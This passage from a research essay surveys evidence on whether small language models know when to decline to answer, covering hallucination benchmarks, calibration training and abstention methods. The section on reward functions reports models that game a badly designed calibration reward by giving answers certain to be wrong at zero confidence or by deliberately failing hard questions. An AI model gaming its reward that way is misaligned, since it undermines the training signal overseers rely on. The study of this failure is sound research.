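A probe can also predict many mistakes correctly, for models of any size, just by learning that questions about obscure people are usually hard. Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of two 12B models suggests that this kind of general difficulty, rather than anything specific to the model, accounts for much of P(IK). Such a probe can still help a user decide which answers to check, but its AUROC is weak evidence that the model can tell which facts it doesn't know.

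## Do small models say "I don't know" more often than large ones?

A model's internal signals help users only if the model acts on them, answering when it knows and declining when it doesn't. If OpenAI's argument holds for small models in general, they should decline more often than large ones because they have more gaps in their knowledge. In two recent families, the smallest models do decline much more readily than the largest, but in another they almost never decline. Training seems to matter more than size. A model can also easily decline often without declining when it doesn't know the answer, and the usual measure of hallucination doesn't capture this difference.

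### Two small models with similar accuracy

OpenAI's post includes SimpleQA results for two of the company's smaller models, gpt-5-thinking-mini and the older o4-mini.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

Their accuracy differs by only two points, but o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers. A model's hallucination rate is the share of the questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly instead of declining. That is 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 99% for o4-mini. (OpenAI uses the same term for wrong answers as a share of all questions, which gives 26% and 75%.)

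The newer model also seems to have declined questions it would probably have got wrong. If it had answered a random 48% of the questions with o4-mini's success rate, it would have got about 12% of the whole set right, but it got 22%. This comparison assumes that the two models would get about the same number right if they answered every question, and the newer one might get more, since it could have got some of the declined questions right. Even so, two "mini" models from one company can behave in nearly opposite ways, which is hard to explain by size.

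Within a single generation of models, the smaller ones usually hallucinate more. *HalluHard* (2026) tests models in multi-turn conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and coding. The average hallucination rate across the four areas was 85% for GPT-5-nano, 76% for GPT-5-mini and 72% for GPT-5. The rate fell more steeply across Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, from 80% for Haiku to 66% for Sonnet and 60% for Opus. GPT-5.2 had a rate of 59%, so moving from GPT-5 to a newer version lowered the rate by 13 points, as much as moving from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5. These rates don't show whether the larger models hallucinated less because they knew more or because they declined to answer more often.

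### AA-Omniscience

To tell knowledge from caution, researchers have to count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, did this for 36 models in *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed any that were ambiguous or too easy. Each question has a short, exact answer. For example, one asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the answer is 24.8. The models had no search tools, and the prompt told them to be clear if they didn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

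A second model graded each response as right, partially right, wrong or declined. "25" would count as partially right for the coal question. If $c$, $p$, $w$ and $d$ are the numbers of responses in these four groups, the two main measures are

$$\text{Omniscience Index}=100\cdot\frac{c-w}{c+p+w+d},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{w}{p+w+d}.$$

The index runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds, so a model scores above zero only if it gives more right answers than wrong ones.

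Only three of the 36 models achieved this. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8, although Grok 4 and GPT-5 were more accurate. The table also shows the share of each model's answers that were right, excluding partially right ones. That column and the hallucination rate for Opus are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Share of answers that were right |
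|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | 54% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39% | 81% | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 42% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku, the smallest model in its family, had a far lower hallucination rate than GPT-5 and a better index, even though it answered less than half as many questions correctly. It is the kind of small model that OpenAI's post describes. Haiku made fewer mistakes because it answered fewer questions, but the answers it did give were wrong slightly more often than GPT-5's.

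Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with published sizes, accuracy clearly rises with the number of parameters, but the hallucination rate doesn't fall consistently and size alone doesn't predict the index. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 scored better on the index than other models of similar or larger size. Haiku was also more reliable than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which had similar accuracy. Jackson and colleagues conclude that reliability depends on something other than scale, such as architecture or training.

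### Four families in 2026

More recent results let us compare sizes within a family. *Jais 3* (Jais Team, 2026) introduced six models for Arabic and English, from 0.9B to 375B parameters, and tested them alongside many others. One of the tests was AA-Omniscience, apparently the 600 questions that Jackson and colleagues had made public.

These are the results for four families, listed from smallest model to largest. The last column is again calculated from the other two.

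| Family and sizes | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4: E2B, E4B, 12B, 31B | 9.7%, 10.5%, 18.3%, 25.5% | 49%, 23%, 77%, 80% | 18%, 33%, 22%, 30% |
| Qwen3.5: 2B, 4B, 9B, 397B | 9.5%, 15.3%, 18.8%, 34.3% | 61%, 73%, 78%, 88% | 15%, 20%, 23%, 37% |
| Falcon-H1: 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 34B | 9.5%, 9.8%, 11.2%, 20.5% | 99%, 96%, 82%, 81% | 10%, 10%, 13%, 24% |
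| Jais 3: 0.9B, 3.7B, 7B, 32B, 36B, 375B | 4.8%, 15.2%, 14.8%, 15.2%, 16.5%, 20.5% | 15%, 30%, 19%, 14%, 19%, 17% | 25%, 38%, 48%, 55%, 51%, 60% |

The Gemma and Qwen results support OpenAI's argument, because the smaller models in both families more often declined when they didn't have the right answer. The gap between small and large Gemma models was even wider on SimpleQA-Verified, a checked set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. The two smallest had hallucination rates of 17% and 30% on that set, compared with 85% and 89% for the two larger ones. The Falcon results show the opposite trend, with the 1.5B model answering almost everything. The Jais 3 results show no clear trend.

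The differences between model families are larger than most of the differences within them. Jais 3 3.7B and Qwen3.5-4B have almost the same size and accuracy, but their hallucination rates are 30% and 73%. This comparison, like the one between OpenAI's two mini models, suggests that whether a model says "I don't know" instead of guessing depends mostly on how its developers trained it.

Small models do much worse in the last column. In every family, the largest model's answers were right more often than the smallest model's. A small model may rightly decline most questions, but the answers it does give are still more likely to be wrong.

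How often a model declines to answer can also vary between tests. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550B parameters, declined 83% of the questions it didn't get right on AA-Omniscience, but only 3% on SimpleQA-Verified. The AA-Omniscience prompt, which invites models to decline, may explain some of this difference. So a hallucination rate from one test doesn't measure a fixed trait of the model.

### Why a low hallucination rate proves little

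A model that answers every question with "I don't know" has a hallucination rate of 0%. It also gets an Omniscience Index of zero, which Jackson and colleagues point out would have ranked fourth among their 36 models.

They considered this a minor problem because no model in their study declined more than 58% of the questions. But Jais 3 0.9B gave a definite answer to only about 19% of the public questions, so near-blanket abstention does happen in practice.

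Even a model that declines at random can have a low hallucination rate. Suppose a model would get a share $a$ of all questions right if it had to answer, and declines a random share $r$. Ignoring partially right answers, its hallucination rate is

$$h=\frac{(1-a)(1-r)}{1-a(1-r)}.$$

With $a=5\%$ and $r=80\%$, the hallucination rate is 19%. This is lower than the rate of any model in the AA-Omniscience table above, even though the model's refusals are unrelated to whether it would have answered correctly.

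A model that knows a lot can have a high hallucination rate even though most of its answers are right. In the Jais Team's AA-Omniscience results, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a hallucination rate of 94% because it hardly ever declined to answer. But it got 70.5% of the questions right, and the rate covers only the other 29.5%. About 72% of the answers it gave were right. Jais 3 0.9B had a hallucination rate of 15%, but three quarters of its answers were wrong. A user who chose between them by hallucination rate would pick the model whose answers are much less reliable.

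A fair test of when a model says "I don't know" also needs to count the declined questions it could have answered correctly. Few studies report this count, because it requires asking those questions again and insisting on an answer, as Pan and colleagues did for their Refusal Index.

### How many right answers does Jais 3 give up?

The Jais Team unintentionally did something similar to that test when it ran each model twice on SimpleQA-Verified, once with high-effort thinking and once with low. The models declined at least 80% of the questions with high effort but answered nearly all of them with low effort, so the low-effort run gives a rough idea of what each model could have got right.

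The team reports an F-score instead of accuracy. This is the harmonic mean of two shares: right answers among all questions, and right answers among those the model answered. For $N$ questions with $c$ right and $w$ wrong,

$$F=\frac{2c}{N+c+w},\qquad h=\frac{w}{N-c}.$$

Solving these two equations recovers the number of right answers from the published figures:

$$c=N\,\frac{F(1+h)}{2-F(1-h)}$$

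For the largest model with high effort, $F$ is 0.0549 and $h$ is 0.0649, which gives 30 right answers and 63 wrong ones out of 1,000. The table shows the same calculation for all six models.

| Size | High effort: right / wrong / declined | Low effort: right / wrong / declined | Share of answers that were right, high effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 5 / 195 / 800 | 48 / 927 / 25 | 2.5% | 4.9% |
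| 3.7B | 22 / 121 / 857 | 62 / 922 / 16 | 15% | 6.3% |
| 7B | 29 / 154 / 817 | 70 / 926 / 4 | 16% | 7.0% |
| 32B | 26 / 84 / 890 | 88 / 906 / 6 | 24% | 8.9% |
| 36B | 14 / 104 / 882 | 84 / 909 / 7 | 12% | 8.5% |
| 375B | 30 / 63 / 907 | 134 / 861 / 5 | 32% | 13.5% |

Every model lost most of its right answers. The 375B model went from 134 to 30, a loss of 78%, and the others lost between 59% (the 7B model) and 90% (the 0.9B model). Each model also gave hundreds fewer wrong answers. Whether this is a good trade depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

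There is no evidence that the 0.9B model tended to decline the questions it was more likely to get wrong. If it had declined 800 questions at random, it would have had about 10 right answers and 190 wrong ones left, and it actually had 5 and 195. With so few right answers, the difference could be due to chance. Its hallucination rate of 20% therefore reflects only how often it declined.

The 3.7B model declined selectively: it had 22 right answers, when declining at random would have left it with about 9. Its answers were about 2.4 times as likely to be right as when it answered nearly everything, and the improvement was the same for the 375B model. So within this family, the ability to decline questions the model would get wrong seems to appear between 0.9B and 3.7B parameters and doesn't clearly improve after that. Similarly, Hu found that size improved AUROC most below a few billion parameters.

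But declining selectively doesn't make up for a lack of knowledge. The 3.7B model's answers were wrong 85% of the time with high effort, and the 375B model's were wrong 68% of the time, even though their hallucination rates were only 12% and 6%.

These comparisons warrant caution. More thinking may change which questions a model gets right as well as which it declines. When a model left its visible answer blank, the grader judged the last part of its reasoning instead, so it could have counted a model that never finished thinking as declining. The high-effort figures also rest on at most 30 right answers per model.

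It also isn't clear why the models decline. The Jais Team says it did not isolate which part of the training produces the behaviour. The Jais models' training data includes examples in which a model searches Wikipedia for answers to questions it had got wrong, which may have trained them to detect when they need help. The effect of thinking also differs between model families. Gemma 4 12B declined more often with low effort than with high effort, the reverse of Jais 3.

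### Questions that nobody can answer

Two large studies report that size makes little difference to how often models decline to answer, but most of their questions test something other than gaps in a model's knowledge. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions, some answerable and some not. One unanswerable question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, or ask about something nobody knows.

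Even a model that had learned every fact in the world should decline to give the dog's dose, because it has to detect a problem with the question rather than a missing fact.

AbstentionBench mainly measures recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 models with 8B, 70B and 405B parameters and found that size had almost no effect on average recall. Training had a larger effect. Two models with additional training in reasoning had recall 24% lower on average than the versions without it, and they often invented the missing information. Giving these models more tokens for reasoning generally made them decline even less often, the opposite of what happened with Jais 3.

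One of the 20 datasets, FreshQA, comes closer to testing whether a model declines when it lacks the knowledge to answer. Its questions are about facts that change, and Kirichenko and colleagues count a question as unanswerable if its answer changed after the model's training data ended. On these questions, models with higher accuracy were worse at declining. That fits OpenAI's suggestion that a little knowledge makes it harder for a model to say "I don't know", since a model that has learned an outdated answer can give that answer instead of declining. But this is only one dataset, and the models also differed in ways other than how much they had learned.

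*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses AbstentionBench to compare ways of training models from 3B to 32B. It scores each model by F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of refusals that were correct. Here are the scores for the Qwen3 models when the prompt did not mention declining.

| Training | 4B | 8B | 14B |
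|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.1 | 48.3 | 54.2 |
| Standard training in mathematics | 58.6 | 61.7 | 60.8 |
| The researchers' own method | 64.5 | 66.8 | 66.4 |

In each row, the scores for different sizes are within six points of each other. The choice of training changes the score by 12 to 19 points at a given size. The 32B models scored between 61.6 and 66.0, but they come from another family, Olmo 3, and had no reinforcement learning, so they aren't directly comparable. Telling the Qwen3 base models to decline when appropriate raised their scores by 16 to 17 points at every size.

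Li and colleagues think errors in the benchmark partly explain why size seems to matter so little. They checked 35,641 questions with four of their own models, from 4B to 32B, and flagged the 3,821 (11%) on which all four disagreed with the official label. In two of the datasets, MoralChoice and MediQ, they flagged almost a third of the questions.

Some of the flagged labels are clearly wrong. AbstentionBench made some MediQ questions "unanswerable" by deleting most of the patient's details, but one of them still asks which operation removes the entire breast and offers "mastectomy" as an option. The MoralChoice prompt tells the model to answer A or B and not to say that it can't, even though any answer is labeled a mistake. Agreement among the four models doesn't prove that a label is wrong, however, because Li and colleagues trained all four with the same method and they may share blind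 spots.

These errors could hide an advantage of larger models. On the mastectomy question, a model that knows the term will lose credit for answering correctly, while one that doesn't may gain credit for declining. The study by Nguyen and colleagues has the same problem because it took its unanswerable questions from three of the same datasets. Li and colleagues flagged 17% of the questions in KUQ, 11% in SQuAD 2.0 and 7% in MuSiQue. With more accurate labels, the larger models' lead in Nguyen and colleagues' study might have been wider.

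## Can a small model be trained to be calibrated without learning more facts?

If calibration takes much less computation than accuracy, as OpenAI claims, training should be able to make a small model well calibrated without teaching it more facts. Several research groups tested versions of this idea in 2026. Their models improved a lot on the kinds of question they were trained on, but less on other kinds. Lower calibration error didn't always come with better discrimination.

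### A reward for honest confidence

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many responses and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so a wrong guess scores no worse than declining to answer.

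They first tried behavioral calibration in its literal form. Each prompt stated a random threshold $t$. The model earned 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and lost $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, so answering was worthwhile only if its chance of being right was above $t$. This failed because the trained model declined about as often whatever the threshold was, and too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

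In their second method, the model states a confidence $p$ with every answer, and software withholds the answer if $p$ is below the threshold. The model no longer needs to know $t$. For training, Wu and colleagues rescaled the points to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $2t-1$ for declining, which leaves the break-even point at $t$. They then averaged the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. With $v=1$ for a right answer and $v=0$ for a wrong one, the average is

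$$R=\int_0^p(2v-1)\,dt+\int_p^1(2t-1)\,dt=2pv-p^2=v-(p-v)^2.$$

The model's reward is one point for a correct answer, minus the squared error of its confidence, the quantity the Brier score averages. If its true chance of being right is $q$ and it states $p$, its average reward is $2pq-p^2$. This is highest at $p=q$, where it equals $q^2$, so the model can increase its reward both by stating its true chance of being right and by raising that chance.

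Wu and colleagues also tested a confidence signal that PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm they used, already produces. PPO trains a second network, called the critic, to predict the reward. When only right answers earn a reward, the critic's prediction is an estimate of the chance that the answer is right.

### The 4B model on hard maths

All the training questions were maths problems. The main test was BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. The calibration measure is smoothed ECE, which averages over nearby confidence values instead of sorting answers into bins. The last column, calculated from accuracy, shows the Brier score each model would get by always stating its overall success rate.

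| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Smoothed ECE | Brier | Brier of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 29.1% | 0.715 | 0.632 | 0.599 | 0.206 |
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for right answers only | 36.1% | 0.786 | 0.560 | 0.518 | 0.231 |
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for confidence too | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.177 | 0.161 | 0.239 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.699 | 0.431 | 0.387 | 0.248 |
| o4-mini | 52.7% | 0.738 | 0.164 | 0.241 | 0.249 |
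| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.706 | 0.160 | 0.208 | 0.218 |

This strongly supports OpenAI's claim within one domain. The 4B model answered far fewer problems correctly than GPT-5 but was much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Its Brier score was a third lower than that of a constant prediction, while GPT-5's was only 4% lower. The critic was even better calibrated, with a smoothed ECE of 0.061, and had an AUROC of 0.881.

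Accuracy also rose, so the model's ability did not stay fixed. But when Wu and colleagues rewarded only right answers, the model made most of the same gain and ended up badly overconfident. The comparison with GPT-5 is less fair, because the researchers trained the 4B model to state its confidence on maths problems but simply asked the larger models for a number. A large model with the same training might do even better.

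### The same model on SimpleQA

Wu and colleagues then tested the maths-trained model on SimpleQA's factual questions, with no further training. It knew very few of the answers, so this test is closer to the case in OpenAI's argument.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Smoothed ECE | Brier | Brier of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 6.2% | 0.561 | 0.821 | 0.762 | 0.058 |
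| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for confidence too | 5.8% | 0.704 | 0.459 | 0.341 | 0.055 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.556 | 0.451 | 0.436 | 0.248 |
| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 0.664 | 0.307 | 0.327 | 0.250 |
| GLM-4.6 | 20.6% | 0.739 | 0.377 | 0.310 | 0.164 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 30.8% | 0.783 | 0.200 | 0.214 | 0.213 |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.838 | 0.098 | 0.178 | 0.246 |

Every measure of confidence improved while accuracy stayed at about 6%. The higher AUROC matters most, because lowering all the model's confidences equally would not have raised it. Learning to judge maths answers helped the model judge answers about people and dates. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill that models can learn independently of factual knowledge.

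The model's calibration was still poor. According to the abstract, its calibration error was similar to Grok 4's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but the results support this only for Gemini, because Grok 4's error was a third lower.

A constant forecast is a harder baseline to beat. A model that stated 5.8% for every answer would have a Brier score of about 0.055 and almost no calibration error. The trained model's Brier score was six times as high. Adding its accuracy to its calibration error, as with Shen's models, suggests that training cut its average confidence from about 88% to about 52%, which is still far above its accuracy of about 6%.

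Wu and colleagues report how often a model would make the right choice, giving correct answers and withholding wrong ones, if it withheld every answer with a stated confidence below 50%. The trained model would choose correctly on 54% of questions, so it would still give wrong answers to between 40% and 46% of all questions. Withholding every answer would have been the right choice 94% of the time.

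Wu and colleagues cite OpenAI's Māori example. By that reasoning, the 4B model should have been much easier to calibrate on SimpleQA, where it is nearly always wrong, than on BeyondAIME. But it was much worse calibrated on SimpleQA, perhaps because it had learned how often it is right about maths and had no way to learn that it is right far less often about obscure facts.

Platt scaling could correct the trained model's average confidence with a few hundred graded answers, and its ranking of answers would then be useful. If the confidences of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.704 means that the tenth of answers with the highest confidence would be right about 16% of the time, compared with 6% overall. That is a real gain from training, but few users would accept answers with such low accuracy.

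### When a calibration reward destroys accuracy

A constant forecast at least does not reduce accuracy. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a badly chosen reward can produce near-perfect calibration by making a model answer every question incorrectly.

Suppose the only reward is the negative squared error of the model's confidence (the negative Brier score), with nothing added for a correct answer. If the model's answer has a 40% chance of being correct, the best confidence to report is 40%, which earns −0.24 on average. The model can instead earn 0, the highest possible reward, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. This takes no knowledge, whereas earning 0 with a correct answer takes knowledge the model may lack. The Brier and logarithmic scores are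 both proper scores, so they reward accurate confidence in whatever answer the model gives, but they don't reward choosing a good answer.

Tan and colleagues confirmed this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. When either score was the only reward, accuracy fell to 0.03% or less on every maths and reading test they used. Some of the model's responses during this training were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which the grader counted as wrong. The model had in effect learned to abstain on every question. When they rewarded only right answers, the same model got 95% right on easy problems from the BigMath dataset.

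Adding a point for right answers removes the problem if the point is large enough. Under the reward that Wu and colleagues used, a model with chance $q$ earns $q^2$ on average by answering honestly, which is never less than the 0 it would earn by being wrong on purpose. If the squared error counts double, honest answering earns

$$q-2q(1-q)=q(2q-1),$$

which is negative whenever $q$ is below one half. A model then gains by deliberately failing the questions it finds hard. The logarithmic score plus one point has a similar effect below about 65%.

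The next table gives the 3B model's accuracy on questions that come with source documents, two of which the researchers removed at random. Questions are hard when they require the removed sources, because the model must then answer from memory.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for a right answer | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| 1 point, minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
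| 1 point, minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| 1 point, plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared error only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the weight of the squared error made the model lose about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. Small models are more prone to this problem than large ones because there are more questions they are unlikely to get right.

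Tan and colleagues also work out the general conditions a reward must meet. It must be a proper score, the reward for a right answer must rise with confidence while the reward for a wrong answer falls, and even at the lowest confidence a right answer must get at least as much reward as a wrong one. Squared error alone breaks the last condition, since at 10% confidence it gives −0.81 for a right answer and −0.01 for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues prove that any reward built by averaging over thresholds, as Wu and colleagues did, meets all the conditions.

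A reward that passes the test can still train a model badly. One such reward reduced the 3B model's accuracy on easy problems in DeepMath, another maths dataset, from 53% to 33%.

### Lower calibration error with worse discrimination

Even with a sound reward, reinforcement learning may correct a model's average confidence without teaching it much about individual answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the confidence that models state before training. Three models, including Qwen3-8B, gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses.

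Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model actually generates. If a model almost never states 20%, training rarely shows it that 20% would have earned more. Suppose the model states confidence value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the value earns $u_i$ on average, and all values together earn $J$ on average. If $\eta_i$ is the raw score that sets $\pi_i$, then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J).$$

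Training therefore pushes the model towards a better confidence value in proportion to how often the model already uses that value. After training with the reward that Wu and colleagues used, Qwen3-8B was 39.1% less accurate on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues add a stage called CalibSFT before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each training question and rewrite the confidence in each one. The new confidence is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 100% if it was right and 0% if it was wrong. If 20 of the 50 responses are right, those 20 get 70% and the other 30 get 20%. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples at each confidence value. It learns reasoning only from the right responses, but learns confidence from all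 of them.

They trained Qwen3-8B on maths and tested it on eight sets of maths problems and eight other sets, which include trivia and questions about supplied passages. The last three columns are averages over the eight non-maths sets. RLCR is the reinforcement learning method that uses the reward described above.

| Training | Maths AUROC | Maths ECE | Other AUROC | Other ECE | Other Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
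| None | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 | 0.452 |
| CalibSFT | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 | 0.292 |
| RLCR | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 | 0.311 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 | 0.232 |

CalibSFT alone improved both calibration and discrimination on maths. On the other questions, it nearly halved the calibration error but made discrimination slightly worse. Someone who measured only ECE would conclude that the model had become more aware of its limits, when it had mainly become less confident.

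Reinforcement learning after CalibSFT repaired this with four of the five methods Wang and colleagues tried, raising AUROC on the other questions above its original level. The model's accuracy on those questions stayed within two points of the original 45%, so it had not learned many more answers.

Always stating 45% on the other questions would give a Brier score of about 0.248. None of the five reinforcement learning methods beat this constant forecast when used alone, but after CalibSFT all five did, by 3% to 12%. This is better evidence for OpenAI's claim than the SimpleQA result, because an 8B model's confidence became more useful than a constant on unfamiliar kinds of question. But the margin is small, and it took two stages of training.

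### Do smaller models learn calibration as easily?

Testing whether size matters requires comparing models of different sizes. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three sizes of Qwen3 given the same training. The training used 500 labelled examples from a multiple-choice test of common sense and, separately, 500 from a test of whether a message is safe. The models learned to produce the correct label directly, and confidence was the probability of the label they chose. The table shows ECE before and after training.

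| Test | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (training domain) | 0.299 → 0.074 | 0.210 → 0.088 | 0.168 → 0.060 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.190 → 0.046 | 0.107 → 0.048 | 0.072 → 0.043 |
| OpenAI Moderation (training domain) | 0.162 → 0.035 | 0.243 → 0.053 | 0.173 → 0.039 |
| XSTest | 0.230 → 0.119 | 0.182 → 0.083 | 0.155 → 0.068 |

Before training, the 1.7B model had nearly twice the 8B model's calibration error on CommonsenseQA, but after training the two were close. The 1.7B model's accuracy rose by no more than 1.5 points on any of the four tests, so it became better calibrated without becoming much better at the tasks. Yaldiz and colleagues see no consistent trend in calibration with size, although the smallest model still had the highest error on XSTest after training.

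These results suggest that small models can learn calibration about as easily as larger ones, at least on familiar tasks with a fixed set of answers. They are weaker evidence about discrimination, because the study didn't measure AUROC. The 1.7B model's confidences clustered near 100% before training and spread out afterward, which suggests that it learned more than a constant confidence level, but doesn't show how much more. The results differ from Kadavath and colleagues' for P(IK), where the smallest models remained worse calibrated than the largest.

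Reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers made the three Qwen models more accurate but left them very overconfident. Yaldiz and colleagues found out why by looking at the probability of the final label after the model had written out its reasoning. It was above 99% in at least 94% of responses. When they replaced the reasoning with text supporting a different label, the model switched to that label in at least 92% of cases, with a probability near 100%. The final probability reflected how clearly the reasoning pointed to a label, and showed almost nothing about whether the reasoning was sound.

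### Keeping the answers fixed

The cleanest way to hold knowledge constant is to leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate component to predict whether its answers are right. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. The original model answered 2,000 trivia questions four times each. A second copy, with a small set of adjustable weights, learned to make the predictions from those 8,000 graded answers. The system showed an answer only if the predicted chance that it was right exceeded a threshold.

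The baseline was a filter that used the original model's own P(True), corrected with Platt scaling. Both methods filtered the same answers to 2,000 new TriviaQA questions. Averaged over two thresholds, the trained selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of wrong answers among those shown from 23.0% to 14.5%. As a share of all questions, right answers rose from about 15.6% to 26.4%, while wrong answers stayed at about 4.5%. Users would therefore get about 70% more right answers for the same number of wrong ones, without the model learning any new facts.

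The skill transferred badly to another factual test, NQ-Open, where the selector beat the filter but still did worse than declining every question. Terven and colleagues also tried training the answering model itself to decline, and found no consistent gain.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, help explain why training a model to decline can look more successful than it is. They studied three models of 7B and 8B parameters on factual questions. One training method, TruthRL, gives a point for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. They compared each model trained this way with its untrained version, withholding the untrained version's least certain answers, as measured by semantic entropy, until both answered the same share of questions.

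TruthRL made fewer mistakes, but its whole advantage came from better answers. It was no better than semantic entropy at choosing which questions to decline. About 84% of the questions it declined were ones the original model would have got wrong, compared with 85% for semantic entropy. The training was also hard to control, because changing the reward for declining moved coverage by less than five points in eight of nine settings.

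Zhang and colleagues trained the models only to answer correctly, then withheld uncertain answers. Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 points. The trade-off between coverage and errors improved in 28 of 36 combinations of model, test and confidence signal, although AUROC fell in many of those 28.

AUROC can fall even as the answers a model shows become more accurate. Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions right and shows its 500 most confident answers, of which 320 are right. After training, it gets 450 right, and 340 of the 500 it shows are right. If AUROC is calculated only from whether each answer was shown or withheld, it falls from 0.75 to 0.73. But the share of shown answers that are wrong also falls, from 36% to 32%, because the model has more right answers to choose from.

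Because accuracy rose, this result doesn't show that calibration can improve while knowledge stays the same. It suggests a practical alternative, which is to improve the model's answers and then fit a new confidence estimator. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA at 74% coverage, accuracy training raised the error rate from 7.1% to 9.7% when answers were selected by semantic entropy. The error rate fell from 8.2% to 6.0% when they were selected using a probe on the model's activations, refitted after training.

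### Models built to know little

Researchers can also train a model to know fewer facts. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, pretrained models of 135 million to 3 billion parameters on text in which they replaced most names with labels such as PERSON184. The models could still learn grammar and reasoning, but could seldom connect a fact to a particular person or place. For comparison, the researchers trained models of the same sizes on the original text.

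The method suppressed recall. On LAMA, a test of simple facts, the ordinary 3B model got 40.3% right without any supporting text, and the knowledgeless one got 3.8%. This should be the ideal case for OpenAI's argument, because the labels also remove the misleading familiarity of a known name, so a question about when PERSON1 was born clearly can't be answered from memory.

The knowledgeless models were also better calibrated. Among the models trained on the most text, the knowledgeless model had an ECE of 0.076 and an AUROC of 0.806, compared with 0.104 and 0.768 for the ordinary model. But for these questions, the models had a passage containing relevant information. The results show that a model with little knowledge of its own can judge answers it reads in a text, which is a different skill from noticing that it doesn't know something.

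Cohen and colleagues also taught both kinds of model to decline to answer. They let each model answer some training questions, replaced its wrong answers with "I don't know the answer", and trained it again. On LAMA, the knowledgeless models then got an average of 73.6% of the answers they gave right, compared with 52.7% for the ordinary models. The models must have had supporting text here too, since the knowledgeless 3B model answered 30.7% of the questions correctly, eight times as many as it could answer from memory.

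A much closer test of the Māori example would ask the same models to answer or decline without giving them any text. The knowledgeless models would probably do well, because the retraining would replace nearly all their answers with "I don't know the answer". They could then succeed by declining every question, as the smallest Jais 3 model nearly does. To show whether knowing less helps a model recognize its limits, the test would also need questions about facts the models had been allowed to learn.

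## What does each side predict when wrong answers cost points?

A test that mixes questions a model can answer with questions it can't is informative only if the scoring rewards telling them apart. Plain accuracy doesn't, because a wrong guess loses no points. When wrong answers are penalized, a model loses points unless it can detect which questions it can't answer. Small models' scores should therefore differ considerably depending on whether this is easy or hard for them.

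### Stating the threshold in the question

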